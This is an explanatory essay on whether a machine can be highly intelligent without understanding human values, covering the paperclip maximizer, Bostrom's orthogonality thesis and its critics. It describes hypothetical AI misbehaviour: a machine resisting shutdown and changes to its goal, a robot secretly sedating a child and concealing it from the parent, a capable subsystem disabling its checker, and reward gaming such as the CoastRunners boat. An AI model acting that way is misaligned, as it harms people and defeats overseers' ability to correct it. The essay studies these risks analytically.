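# Can a machine be intelligent without understanding human values?

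## The claim in dispute and the terms it uses

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a machine could be highly intelligent without understanding human values. The answer affects how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence might be. If intelligence includes a sense of what people care about, a machine able to outwit humanity would probably also see why it should not harm humanity. Otherwise, a very capable machine could do enormous damage in pursuit of a worthless goal. The standard example is a machine that defeats every human attempt to stop it and turns everything within reach into paperclips. Critics ask how a machine intelligent enough to do this could understand so little about what people value.

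### The paperclip machine

The *paperclip maximizer* example dates from about 2003. The Alignment Forum's entry on it traces it to a mailing list on which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both took part. In the version in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), a well-meaning team of programmers builds a machine far more intelligent than any person but makes a serious mistake in designing its goals. As a result, the machine's only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists any attempt to change that aim and converts first the whole earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories.

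The machine in the story could harm people without hating them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) later explained why. The machine will make more paperclips if it keeps running, so it has a reason to protect itself. It would make fewer if its goal changed, so it also has a reason to protect that goal. Its factories need matter and energy, and people use a lot of both. People might also interfere. Bostrom adds in a footnote that human beings may be threats to such a machine and that "they certainly constitute physical resources". A modest target would not necessarily help. A machine whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to count them again and again. Each check would make it slightly more confident in the count, and if checking didn't use up anything that mattered to its goal, it would have no reason to stop.

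Many retellings of the paperclip story begin with an order. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, for instance, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has people give the machine the goal of maximising paperclip production. Bostrom's original contains only a design error, and on Yudkowsky's reading the goal arises inside the system though nobody wanted paperclips. This affects which objections apply, because a machine cannot have misunderstood a request that nobody made.

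Mitchell is also the source of the best-known form of the puzzle. In the 2023 Munk debate on AI risk, she discussed a scenario similar to the paperclip story, in which a machine given the task of fixing climate change decides to eliminate humans because they are the source of emissions. She called this the "fallacy of dumb superintelligence". As the essay *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* quotes her, the mistake is to suppose that a machine could be smarter than humans in all respects and yet have no common-sense grasp of why people made the request. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a newer version of this objection. It argues that today's language models learn from human writing, which is full of human values, so a model asked how to supply a paperclip factory will never propose human flesh as a raw material, even though it is plentiful.

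### Goals and kinds of intelligence

A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. Paperclips are the machine's final goal, while electricity, factories and its own survival are instrumental. Bostrom's everyday example is the tax return. Hardly anyone has a drive to fill one out, but most people do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with things they do want. A planner adopts and drops instrumental goals as it learns more about the world, but this learning gives it no reason to drop a final goal, because it judges every change of plan by how well the change serves that goal.

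"Intelligence" is the harder word. Bostrom uses it roughly for skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, call this instrumental intelligence and place it in the tradition of decision theory, where an ideal agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action the agent could take, *o* ranges over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(o) is a number representing how much the agent values that outcome. An agent with more instrumental intelligence estimates the probabilities better and considers more and cleverer actions. The calculation takes U as given, with no step for examining it. If U is the number of paperclips, a better calculation yields more paperclips. This model underlies the orthogonality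 thesis, Bostrom's claim that an agent could in principle have more or less any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was.

In ordinary speech, "intelligence" covers more than this. General intelligence is ability across the whole range of tasks that humans can do, and people also question whether a goal, such as a career or a feud, is worth pursuing, and sometimes give it up. On some accounts, judging goals in this way is part of being intelligent. Mitchell includes still more. In a debate with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, described in the post *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, she argued that a machine that failed to see what people mean by incomplete instructions would not be "truly intelligent". The dispute is therefore partly about how to define the word, but the definition does not settle whether anyone could build the paperclip machine or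 change how dangerous it would be.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines the term as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify, because it was good at only one thing. Bostrom's 2003 definition expressly includes "general wisdom and social skills" among the fields in which such a machine would outdo the best human brains. Critics can cite this wording, because it is hard to see how a machine could have better social skills than any human and be unable to tell what people like, fear and resent.

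### How trained systems come to behave as they do

Engineers build language models by training them, whereas the early thought experiments pictured programmers writing a goal into a machine. Engineers start with a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, and show it enormous quantities of human-written text. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the numbers so that the actual next piece would have received a higher probability. Predicting what people write requires a great deal of information about people, including what they praise and condemn. Engineers then train the network further by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The system produces answers or actions, a reward function scores them, and the procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores may come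 from human judgments of which answers are better, or from an automatic check such as whether a program runs.

A reward function scores a machine's behaviour, but unintended behaviour can also score well. Mitchell describes a programmer who wanted his Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and punished collisions of the front bumper. The Roomba learned to drive backward, which avoided the penalty. Researchers call the underlying problem value specification, the difficulty of giving a machine a usable function or description that ranks outcomes as people would.

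According to *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, early writers on the subject expected that a machine might improve too quickly for anyone to intervene, so its makers would have to fix its goals before it had learned anything. Whatever it later learned about human wishes would come too late to help them state those goals. A language model acquires the knowledge first, so its makers can use a fairly small number of human judgments to specify a goal in terms of concepts the network has already formed. The essay counts this as a real gain but does not conclude that the problem is solved, because "actions are guided by goals, which are different from knowledge."

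### Ignorance, literalism and indifference

The claim that a machine doesn't understand human values can mean at least three things. It may not know what people value (ignorance). It may know, but fail to use that knowledge when it interprets instructions (literalism). Or it may know what people value and interpret instructions correctly, but not hold those values itself, meaning that they don't influence what it chooses to do (indifference).

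A parent who needs to make a phone call tells a robot to keep a small child quiet. The robot finds sleeping pills and gives them to the child.

Suppose that it did so out of ignorance, because nothing in its training taught it that parents object to drugging children for convenience. If asked beforehand how the parent would react, it would have predicted thanks. Ignorance of this kind can be remedied with information. The Roomba was an extreme case, since it had no notion of furniture, let alone of why anyone might mind scratches on it.

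A literalist robot would have passed that test. If asked whether parents want their children sedated, it would correctly answer that they would be horrified. But its order-handling software translates "quiet" into a sound level below forty decibels and looks for the fastest way to get there, without using the robot's information about parents. Adding more information would not help, because the robot already has what it needs. Its makers would have to make the software use that information when it interprets an order.

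The indifferent robot makes neither mistake. It knows that the parent would be horrified if it sedated the child, and that "quiet" meant crayons or a story. But its training left it with the final goal of low readings on its microphone, and a sedated child produces lower readings than a child with crayons. It waits until the study door has closed, sedates the child, and puts the bottle back. A better understanding of parents makes matters worse here, because the robot uses that knowledge to avoid being caught.

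Literalism and indifference can also occur separately. A robot could have the final goal of carrying out every order exactly as the speaker intends. When a parent tells it to "keep the child quiet", it fetches crayons. When a burglar says the same words, it does what the burglar intends. It interprets both orders correctly without caring about the child's welfare. A kind babysitter can have the opposite problem. He cares about what the parents want but guesses wrong, and sits the child in front of the television for three hours in a family that forbids it.

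The paperclip machine is like the indifferent robot. In the 2003 paper that describes it, Bostrom expects a superintelligence to surpass people at moral reasoning, in so far as moral questions have answers that reasoning can reach, and he suggests asking one to work out "the real intention of our request". A machine that can do that knows what people value. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to part of his 2014 book, addresses the critics' puzzle with the example of a machine that has the goal of making people smile and pursues it by manipulating their facial muscles. The guide answers that so clever a machine would know what its programmers meant, but its goal would still be the smiles. "Obtuse" is then the wrong word for it, though critics may still doubt that one mind could combine so much knowledge with so little concern.

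Those who issue the warnings, or at least their readers, have also sometimes confused failing to understand human values with failing to care about them. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* concerns a dispute over what Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had predicted. In one of his stories, a genie gets somebody's mother out of a building by throwing her from it. One side took this as a forecast that machines would find common sense very hard, and pointed out that language models had acquired it rather easily. The other side replied that the hard part had always been getting a machine to care.

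The same distinction limits the argument from language models. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* puts the probability that a model would offer human flesh as a satisfactory solution at zero. That cannot be literally right, because a language model gives some probability to every continuation, and might give this one a high probability in a horror story. But the claim is plausible as a description of how such models answer by default. It is strong evidence against ignorance, fairly strong evidence against literalism, and weaker evidence against indifference. A model that gives decent answers because it has learned how decent people write may not keep behaving decently once further training has rewarded it for something else.

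The critics doubt different things. Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, doubts that anyone could insert a goal into a ready-made intelligence, because she expects a machine's objectives to develop together with its intelligence, as a person's do. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, doubts that a machine clever enough to be unstoppable would follow its instructions literally, because it would know that its own reasoning can go wrong and would not dismiss its makers' protests that it had misread them. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental intelligence can serve any goal, but doubt that a general intelligence would leave its own goal unexamined.

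## Bostrom's argument that intelligence and goals can come apart

The expected-utility formula takes an agent's goal as given, and the orthogonality thesis extends this separation of intelligence from goals to minds of every kind. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other. The axes are orthogonal, or at right angles, so an agent's position on one does not determine its position on the other. Each point represents an agent that could in principle exist, including a highly intelligent one whose only final goal is to make paperclips.

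Bostrom begins by warning against judging all minds by human ones. Human minds vary little compared with the range of possible minds. Even the brains of Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the television comedian, would look nearly identical, though the two seem about as different as people can be. An evolved alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring, but a machine need not, and Bostrom imagines one whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

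The words "more or less" in the thesis cover some exceptions. A very simple mind can't have very complex goals, because it lacks the memory to store them and the processing power to connect them to its decisions. A mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), the fullest defence of the thesis, concedes that it is false "taken literally" and adds another exception for goals too unwieldy to use. An agent could hardly act intelligently if it needed five planets' worth of material to write its goal down, or twenty years to consult it.

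Armstrong therefore defends a restricted version, on which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is of feasible complexity and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He leaves out agents of low intelligence because making an agent less intelligent is easy. He also limits his claim to which agents could exist and doesn't address how goals change as a mind grows. Even the restricted version gives little support to the hope that intelligence brings decency. It allows a highly intelligent agent whose final goal is to make paperclips, since that goal is simple and doesn't refer to intelligence.

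### The argument in steps

Bostrom's reasoning comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.
2. Skill of this kind can serve any final goal.
3. So high intelligence rules out no final goal.

The first premise is a choice about how to use a word, so readers can decline to adopt it but can't refute it. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which Bostrom covers in a single sentence.

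Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives an argument for Bostrom's claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently. If aliens offered humanity a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special intellectual trouble earning it. They would ask how many paperclips each policy would produce and which policies would produce the most. They would also go on eating and doing science, since starving or ignorant people make few paperclips. A mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same questions and could answer them equally well.

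People who make paperclips for money don't have to believe that paperclips matter. A mind with paperclips as its final goal, however, would have to keep that goal while it learned, examined itself and perhaps rewrote its own code, and some goals may be harder to keep than others. Arbital accepts that such difficulties would count against the thesis. Its weak form of the thesis claims only that for any achievable goal, some possible agent pursues it. Its strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to some fact about itself.

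The argument may also prove too much. If the range of possible minds is so vast that some of them must want paperclips, then some must also believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital grants that the number of possible minds supports both conclusions equally, and so gives little support to the stronger versions of the thesis. But the two cases have different consequences, since an engineer who believed that 2 + 2 = 5 would miscalculate loads and build bridges that fell down, while one who wanted paperclips could calculate loads as accurately as anyone. This is a good reply as long as having a strange goal doesn't make a mind less accurate.

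### If Hume was wrong about belief and motive

David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, held that beliefs alone cannot make anyone act. Believing that her soup is hot makes a diner blow on it only if she wants to avoid burning her tongue. On Hume's view, a belief about what is good also needs a desire to go with it before it leads to action. If Hume was right, Bostrom's thesis withstands the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is good and that this discovery would change what it wanted.

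Bostrom welcomes this support, but his argument does not depend on it. He describes three ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate action by themselves.

A strong enough desire might outweigh the belief. A smoker can be moved by the thought of lung cancer and still smoke. Similarly, a machine might have some motive to spare people and a far stronger one to make paperclips. On this answer, intelligence does bring a little decency, and the answer works only if that decency is too weak to affect what the machine does.

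Alternatively, a machine might become more intelligent without limit and never acquire the motivating beliefs. It could learn the melting point of steel and how people in Ohio vote without forming any belief that would, by itself, motivate it to be kind.

Finally, Bostrom suggests that a system could be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. Natural selection gives some idea of what he means, because it produced eyes and wings without believing or wanting anything. A theory of how beliefs motivate humans would not apply to such a system. Bostrom still has to assume that someone could build it to pursue whatever goal they chose.

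He also separates intelligence from rationality, using an example from Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit argues that this concern is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on whether it is, because the man could still be an excellent planner. He could schedule a painful operation for a Tuesday, compare the surgeons and find the cheapest flight without making a factual error.

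Bostrom argues that the thesis could still hold even if there are objective moral facts and anyone who fully understood them would be moved to act on them. He says an agent could be flawless at instrumental reasoning but lack "some faculty required for the full comprehension" of those facts. Critics have most reason to attack this claim, which describes a mind that is better than every human at physics, strategy and persuasion but cannot grasp that cruelty is wrong. The claim also fits poorly with Bostrom's own expectation, in 2003, that a superintelligence would surpass people at moral reasoning.

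Bostrom's suggestion that an intelligent machine might lack a moral faculty is only a fallback, in case moral facts exist and motivate everyone who understands them. A machine without that faculty might still know human values in the sense of being able to predict them. A colour-blind physicist can learn which wavelengths people call red and use an instrument to predict what they will say about a tomato. But colour vision depends on particular cells in the eye, which a person can lack while everything else works. Moral thinking may not have a separate faculty that could be left out, because it seems to draw on abilities that serve many other purposes, such as spotting inconsistencies and imagining another person's position.

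Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, defends Bostrom's thesis without assuming that the machine is unable to understand morality. He allows that a superintelligence might give the best available answers to moral questions and write the best ethics papers. If its only final goal were to make paperclips, it would still have no motive to act on those answers. This argument is easier to defend than one that relies on moral ignorance, although some moral internalists would deny that such a machine was making sincere moral judgments.

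### How much follows from the definition

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the instrumental notion of intelligence into a formula. They wanted a measure that could apply to people, dogs and computer programs alike. From the informal definitions that experts had given, they extracted a common core, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as

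Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. A reward is a number between 0 and 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
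- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward can never exceed 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts four times as much as one that takes 12.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

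Deep Blue gets a very low score, because it collects much reward only in chess, which takes many bits to describe and so has little weight. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after which observations would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment it might be in, treats the simpler ones as more likely, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment.

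In this framework, the environment determines what earns reward. Legg and Hutter write that the agent maximises reward, "so in a sense its goal is fixed", although in a broader sense the goal is flexible, because the reward may come from winning a game or solving a puzzle. An agent with a high score can therefore pursue a vast range of goals. The formula also gives no extra weight to kindness, so an environment that rewards nursing patients counts the same as one that rewards poisoning them if both take the same number of bits to describe. This makes the second premise of Bostrom's argument close to true by definition for goals that reach the agent as rewards.

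But the thesis concerns agents' final goals, and the measure isn't neutral about them. In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) extended the measure to include punishments, which are negative rewards. For every agent they defined a dual, which behaves as the original would if it mistook every reward for a punishment and vice versa. The dual is as skilled at collecting punishments as the original is at collecting rewards. They proved that, if the measure treats each environment and its mirror image as equally complex, the dual's score is exactly the negative of the original's, −Υ(π). An agent that ignores rewards scores 0.

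On the measure Υ, an agent that skillfully seeks punishment ranks below one that repeats a single action forever. A machine that pursued paperclips and ignored the reward signal would score 0, however well it made them. Alexander and Hutter also consider using the absolute value of the score. The punishment-seeker would then score the same as its reward-seeking counterpart, but the paperclip machine would still score 0. If intelligence is Υ, then every highly intelligent agent pursues reward, which rules out most of the combinations of high intelligence and goals on Bostrom's graph. A defender of the thesis needs a broader definition of intelligence that credits agents for skill at pursuing their own goals.

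### One planner and two opposite goals

A small program shows what it means for a goal to be separate from the skill that serves it. A robot carries a child's medicine across a room of nine squares, three by three. The sickbed is in the top right corner and an open drain is in the bottom left. The robot can move up, down, left or right, and the run ends when it enters either corner. A reward table gives +1 for entering the bed's square, −1 for entering the drain's and 0 for entering any other. The planner gives every square a value of 0 to begin with and then updates the seven ordinary squares again and again by the rule

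V(s) = the largest value, over the available moves, of R(s′) + 0.9 × V(s′)

Here s is the robot's current square, s′ is the square it would move to, and R(s′) is the reward for entering that square. The factor of 0.9 makes a later reward worth less than an earlier one. After one round of updates, the two squares next to the bed have the value 1. After two rounds, the squares two steps from the bed have the value 0.9, and after three, the squares three steps away have the value 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The values then stop changing. From the centre, the robot moves up or right, to a square worth 1, and delivers the medicine on its second step.

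Now suppose that somebody swaps the two signs in the reward table, so that the drain earns +1 and the bed −1. The same code produces a mirror image of the first plan:

| Square | Value when the bed earns +1 | Value when the drain earns +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Top middle | 1 | 0.81 |
| Middle left | 0.81 | 1 |
| Centre | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Middle right | 1 | 0.81 |
| Bottom middle | 0.81 | 1 |
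| Bottom right | 0.9 | 0.9 |

From the centre, the robot now moves down or left and drops the medicine into the drain on its second step. It plans just as well as before, and the planning code hasn't changed. In this program, the goal is a parameter that the user can set independently of everything else. A larger room or a faster computer would make the robot better at reaching either corner without making it favour the bed.

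A trained neural network may have no such parameter. If engineers trained a network to play the robot's part with the first reward table, its numbers would together produce moves towards the bed, but none of them would be the reward table. To get a robot that sought the drain, they would normally have to retrain the network, and what it had learned about the room might be hard to separate from its tendency to head for the bed. Armstrong likewise calls the thesis trivially true of a program with a replaceable utility function, but accepts that neural networks, evolved programs and human beings need a separate argument. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* criticises classical decision theory for assuming from the outset that the variables for knowledge are independent of the variables for value, an assumption that the nine-square room illustrates but does not test.

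### Which of these agents could anyone build?

Armstrong makes a separate argument by working out what a critic would have to believe. If no efficient agent with some goal G can exist, then no training or evolutionary pressure could ever produce one, and a society that spent a million years and enormous resources on designing one would fail. A rich society that set out to achieve G itself would also fail, because Armstrong counts a society as a kind of agent. He finds this last consequence especially hard to believe, and for paperclips he is surely right, since a nation that badly needed them would make a great many.

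However, it would be making them for the sake of something else, just like the people the aliens paid. Armstrong answers with the example of a man held at gunpoint, who will put all his intelligence into the gunman's project and is no less clever for being threatened. Armstrong proposes building both roles into one machine. One part is highly capable and values its own survival above everything. The other is a simple checker that monitors progress towards G and erases the capable part if progress stops. Armstrong treats an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, and by that test the whole machine has the goal G. A critic can reply that the capable part only wants to survive and so has every reason to disable the checker.

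His argument from oracles is harder to reject. An oracle is a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a certain action. Suppose a machine of human ability with the goal G were connected to one. Before each decision, the machine would ask the oracle what each option would lead to, then pick the option that best serves G. Together, they would act as a superintelligence with the goal G. Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore hold that such oracles are impossible, although any superintelligence would need to predict the results of its own actions. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the oracle answers everyone truthfully. An oracle with aims of its own might refuse to help with some goals or give misleading answers.

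Armstrong distinguishes two ways of denying the thesis. Convergence is the view that every superintelligence people design would end up with one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness is the view that large categories of goals are out of reach. He argues that Convergence is very unlikely, because designers who wanted their machine to have a particular goal would do all they could to stop it from drifting away from that goal, and Convergence requires them to fail every time, even when forewarned. He admits that this argument is weaker against Incompleteness, which is all a critic needs to show to refute the thesis.

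If the orthogonality thesis fails for some goals, that might not be good news. In the discussion beneath the Arbital entry on the thesis, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected to readers who said they were 99 per cent confident in it. He wrote that this figure seems "clearly crazy" if the thesis covers agents that must be as efficient as any others. Perhaps engineers can reliably train a powerful system only to pursue goals about its own inputs, such as a reward signal. Many goals about the outside world would then be unavailable, and Christiano thought human values were much more likely to be among them than the goal of making paperclips.

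### The argument from reinforcement learning

Dung looks for support in how engineers already build machines. Most leading AI systems go through some reinforcement learning, and Dung argues that a system can become excellent at earning rewards under more or less any reward function. He uses "goal" to mean only a pattern in what a system does. In that sense, the reward function seems to determine the system's final goal, which would make the goal independent of the system's skill. The main practical limit he mentions is that rewards must not be too sparse, since a system that almost never receives one has almost nothing to learn from.

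He cites programs that perform very well at something pointless. The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*, which describes a program trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Instead, the program found an isolated lagoon where it could circle, hitting the same targets repeatedly and scoring highly without finishing.

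DeepMind (2020) attributes the behaviour to reward shaping, which means giving a learner small rewards on the way to the real objective. Shaping speeds up learning, but it can also change which strategy is best. A safer scheme would reward the boat for getting closer to the finish and subtract the same amount for moving away, so that a full circle earned nothing. CoastRunners gave points for each target and no penalty for turning back, which made circling the best strategy.

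The boat is good evidence that skill at a game can serve a worthless objective, but poor evidence about machines that understand people, because the program didn't understand what a race was. Like the Roomba that learned to drive backward, it didn't know what its designers wanted, so it couldn't knowingly disregard their wishes. Dung acknowledges this gap and leaves open whether engineers could use any reward function at all to train the ability to solve a wide range of complex, real-world problems. If only some reward functions can produce that ability, high intelligence restricts goals, at least indirectly. He adds that systems trained without reinforcement learning may not have final goals at all, in which case his argument wouldn't apply to them.

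Dung's argument also depends on treating the reward function as the goal, and the two can differ. A system may earn its reward throughout training by pursuing something that was only correlated with it. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation when the difference shows up in new situations. In one example, a program that should be opening chests collects keys and ignores the chests. Cases like this weaken the claim that the reward fixes the goal, but they aren't evidence that capable systems drift towards good goals.

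### Possibility and likelihood

The main objection to all these arguments is that they show what kinds of systems could exist but provide very little evidence about which kinds to expect. Bostrom himself notes that although the thesis makes almost any combination of goal and intelligence logically possible, giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might still be hard in practice. Armstrong expects the first advanced systems to come from particular teams using particular methods to aim at a narrow range of goals. He thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to those teams that they must deliberately give their systems good goals.

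Some writers have tried to move from what is possible to what is likely by counting possibilities. In a 2010 talk, the researcher Joshua Fox pointed out that the atoms of the universe could form countless arrangements and that humanity could survive in very few of them. Lincoln Cannon (2010) reports the argument in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* and calls it emotionally compelling. The argument would be strong if engineers picked goals at random from all the possible ones, but they don't, and a count of possible goals can't show how often their methods produce goals they didn't intend.

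Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, examine three ways an intelligent machine might become benevolent. It might find that treating people well benefits it. It might acquire a lasting disposition to be kind, perhaps because others trust and reward agents who have one. Or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that none of these is reliable unless the designers have prepared for it. LessWrong's *Benevolence*, an encyclopedia entry that Fox helped to edit, gives the main reasons. Cooperation benefits rough equals because they can reward and punish each other, but people could do little to reward or punish a far more powerful machine. The machine would also be unlikely to start valuing people for their own sake because, like the paperclip machine, it would have a reason to protect its present goals.

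Fox used the human treatment of animals, especially horses, as an example of what happens when power is very unequal. Lincoln Cannon (not Müller's co-author) replied that the growing influence of the animal rights movement was evidence to the contrary. The movement does show that concern can spread to creatures that can't retaliate, but the people who extended that concern were already capable of sympathy, and the dispute is about whether a machine would be. Lincoln Cannon also asked whether a machine that destroyed the conditions it needed for its own success would deserve to be called superintelligent. That is a fair objection to a machine that destroys its own factories, but it doesn't apply to one that can make paperclips without people.

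*If Anyone Builds It*, a website that warns of catastrophe from AI, openly makes the claim about likelihood. Its page on instrumental convergence first presents the thesis as a claim about what is possible in principle, then adds that superintelligences built with current methods can in practice end up with an enormous variety of final goals, which researchers find hard to predict or shape. The second claim is the one that matters for risk, and it needs evidence about training.

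*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes that such evidence exists. It accepts that goals misgeneralise to some degree when systems enter unfamiliar situations, but argues that no known example comes close to the degree a catastrophe would require, and that many examples involve very simple systems. It adds that any current language model could explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests is a mistake, though this concerns what models know rather than what they pursue. The point about degree is stronger, because a program that hoards keys is far from a machine that would destroy humanity for a trivial goal.

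The thesis can still support a modest conclusion about risk. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney takes the thesis to be that great skill at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare or an aversion to power. Tarsney concludes that if agents with most possible final goals would tend to seek power, the makers of a highly capable system should not be extremely confident, before deploying it, that it won't do so.

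## The objection that intelligence cannot work without values

The programmer of the planner that carried medicine across nine squares had already decided what it should consider: the nine squares, two corners and four moves. Critics of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis argue that a machine in the real world would have to make this selection itself, and that it could do so only if it already cared about things. On this view, values are part of how thinking works, and a mind that cared only about paperclips would never become clever enough to be dangerous.

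### Mitchell's case against pure intelligence

In a 2019 New York Times article, Mitchell described human intelligence as "a strongly integrated system" whose parts, including emotions, desires and a sense of self, can't easily be separated. She suspects that emotions and biases are what make people generally intelligent social beings, whereas forecasters of superintelligence tend to treat them as defects that a better mind would lack. If she is right, a general AI's objectives would grow along with its other abilities, and common sense and social judgment would temper how it pursued them.

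Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, traces the belief in a pure intelligence to an older assumption that all thinking happens in the brain, while the body only supplies information and carries out commands. She challenges this assumption with research on embodied cognition, the theory that thinking depends on perception, action and emotion. The brain structures that control thinking have extensive links to those for sensing and moving, and people talk about abstract things in bodily terms, such as grasping an idea or falling behind with work. In a 2022 essay for Quanta Magazine, she wrote that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the possibility of a machine intelligence that has no goals until people insert them. A general AI, she argued, would more likely get its goals from "its own social and cultural upbringing".

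In 2019 Mitchell wrote that general intelligence "cannot exist" without values and social judgment, though she admitted in the same article, "I can't prove it". In 2021 she wrote only that it was unclear whether these attributes could be separated, and listed the matter among the field's open questions. This uncertainty is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about superintelligence, but it doesn't rule out the paperclip machine.

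Psychologists and neuroscientists have found no pure intelligence, but they study people and other animals, all of which evolved, so they would have found none whether or not an engineer could build one. Mitchell has better evidence from the history of her own field. In the 1980s, companies took up expert systems, programs that followed rules supplied by human specialists. The programs often failed in new situations because the specialists also relied on common sense that they had never thought to put into a rule. People who expected intelligence to be neatly separable have therefore been wrong before. But the expert systems mostly lacked knowledge, and values can't replace it. For example, compassion wouldn't stop a program from prescribing a drug for a dead patient if the program didn't know what death is.

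Mitchell also doubts that a thinking machine would keep a computer's speed and precision. She cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". A person's neurons perform complex calculations all day, yet nobody can direct those calculations to add up a grocery bill. The same may well be true of thinking machines, but they could still use a calculator, as people do.

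Some of Mitchell's remarks about what machines can't do described the systems of the time and have dated. In 2019 she expected general AI to take "many decades, if not centuries". In 2022 she called it a major problem that language models couldn't tell truth from falsehood, and she wrote that attempts to teach machines ethics had been of little use for reasoning about real situations. In August 2026 Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who also argues against the orthogonality thesis, wrote in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that chatbots' answers were virtually indistinguishable from those of an intelligent person with very deep and broad expertise. Chatbots have no bodies and had no childhood. Their success counts against the idea that an intelligent system needs a body of its own, though Mitchell could reply that they learned from the writing of people with bodies.

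### Needs, relevance and "giving a damn"

The idea that thinking depends on caring is older than the debate about superintelligence. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that facts are relevant only in light of some human purpose. The weight of chess pieces, for example, never matters to a player but may matter to a manufacturer. Someone betting on a horse race looks at the horse's age, its past results and the jockey. Occasionally something else decides the race, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or, in an example Dreyfus took from the philosopher Charles Taylor, the death of the jockey's mother the day before. A bettor who hears of the death sees at once that it matters. A computer would have to find it in a huge store of facts, where nobody would have thought to file the effects of grief under horse racing. If the computer searched everything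 connected with men and horses, it would also retrieve irrelevant facts, such as those about centaurs.

An engineer might respond by giving the computer a utility function, a list of objectives and their priorities, so that it could rank facts by their relevance to those objectives. Dreyfus thought this would fail because a computer consults its list at intervals, whereas a person's interest in a goal shapes what he notices from the start. He also argued that human needs begin vague and become definite only when something satisfies them. For example, a man doesn't need a particular woman until he falls in love with her, and then everything else in his life changes in importance. The psychologist N. S. Sutherland had called hunger, thirst and the sexual drive "parochial", because one could imagine an intelligent system without them. Dreyfus replied that bodily needs like these give people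 their sense of the task at hand.

The objection's firmest support is a result from the pattern-recognition researcher Satosi Watanabe, which Dreyfus also discusses. Logic alone doesn't settle which things are alike. If any way of picking out some of a duck, a swan and a teapot counts as a property, the duck and the swan share exactly two properties: one picks out just those two, and the other picks out all three things. The duck and the teapot also share exactly two. With n things, every pair shares 2^(n−2) properties. The duck resembles the swan more than it resembles the teapot only for someone who gives more weight to "is a bird" than to "is either a duck or a teapot". Any mind that sorts the world into kinds must therefore treat some properties as more important than others, and Watanabe held that this depends on a system of values. However, his result doesn't favour any particular weighting,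 so one that served paperclip production would meet the requirement as well as a benevolent one.

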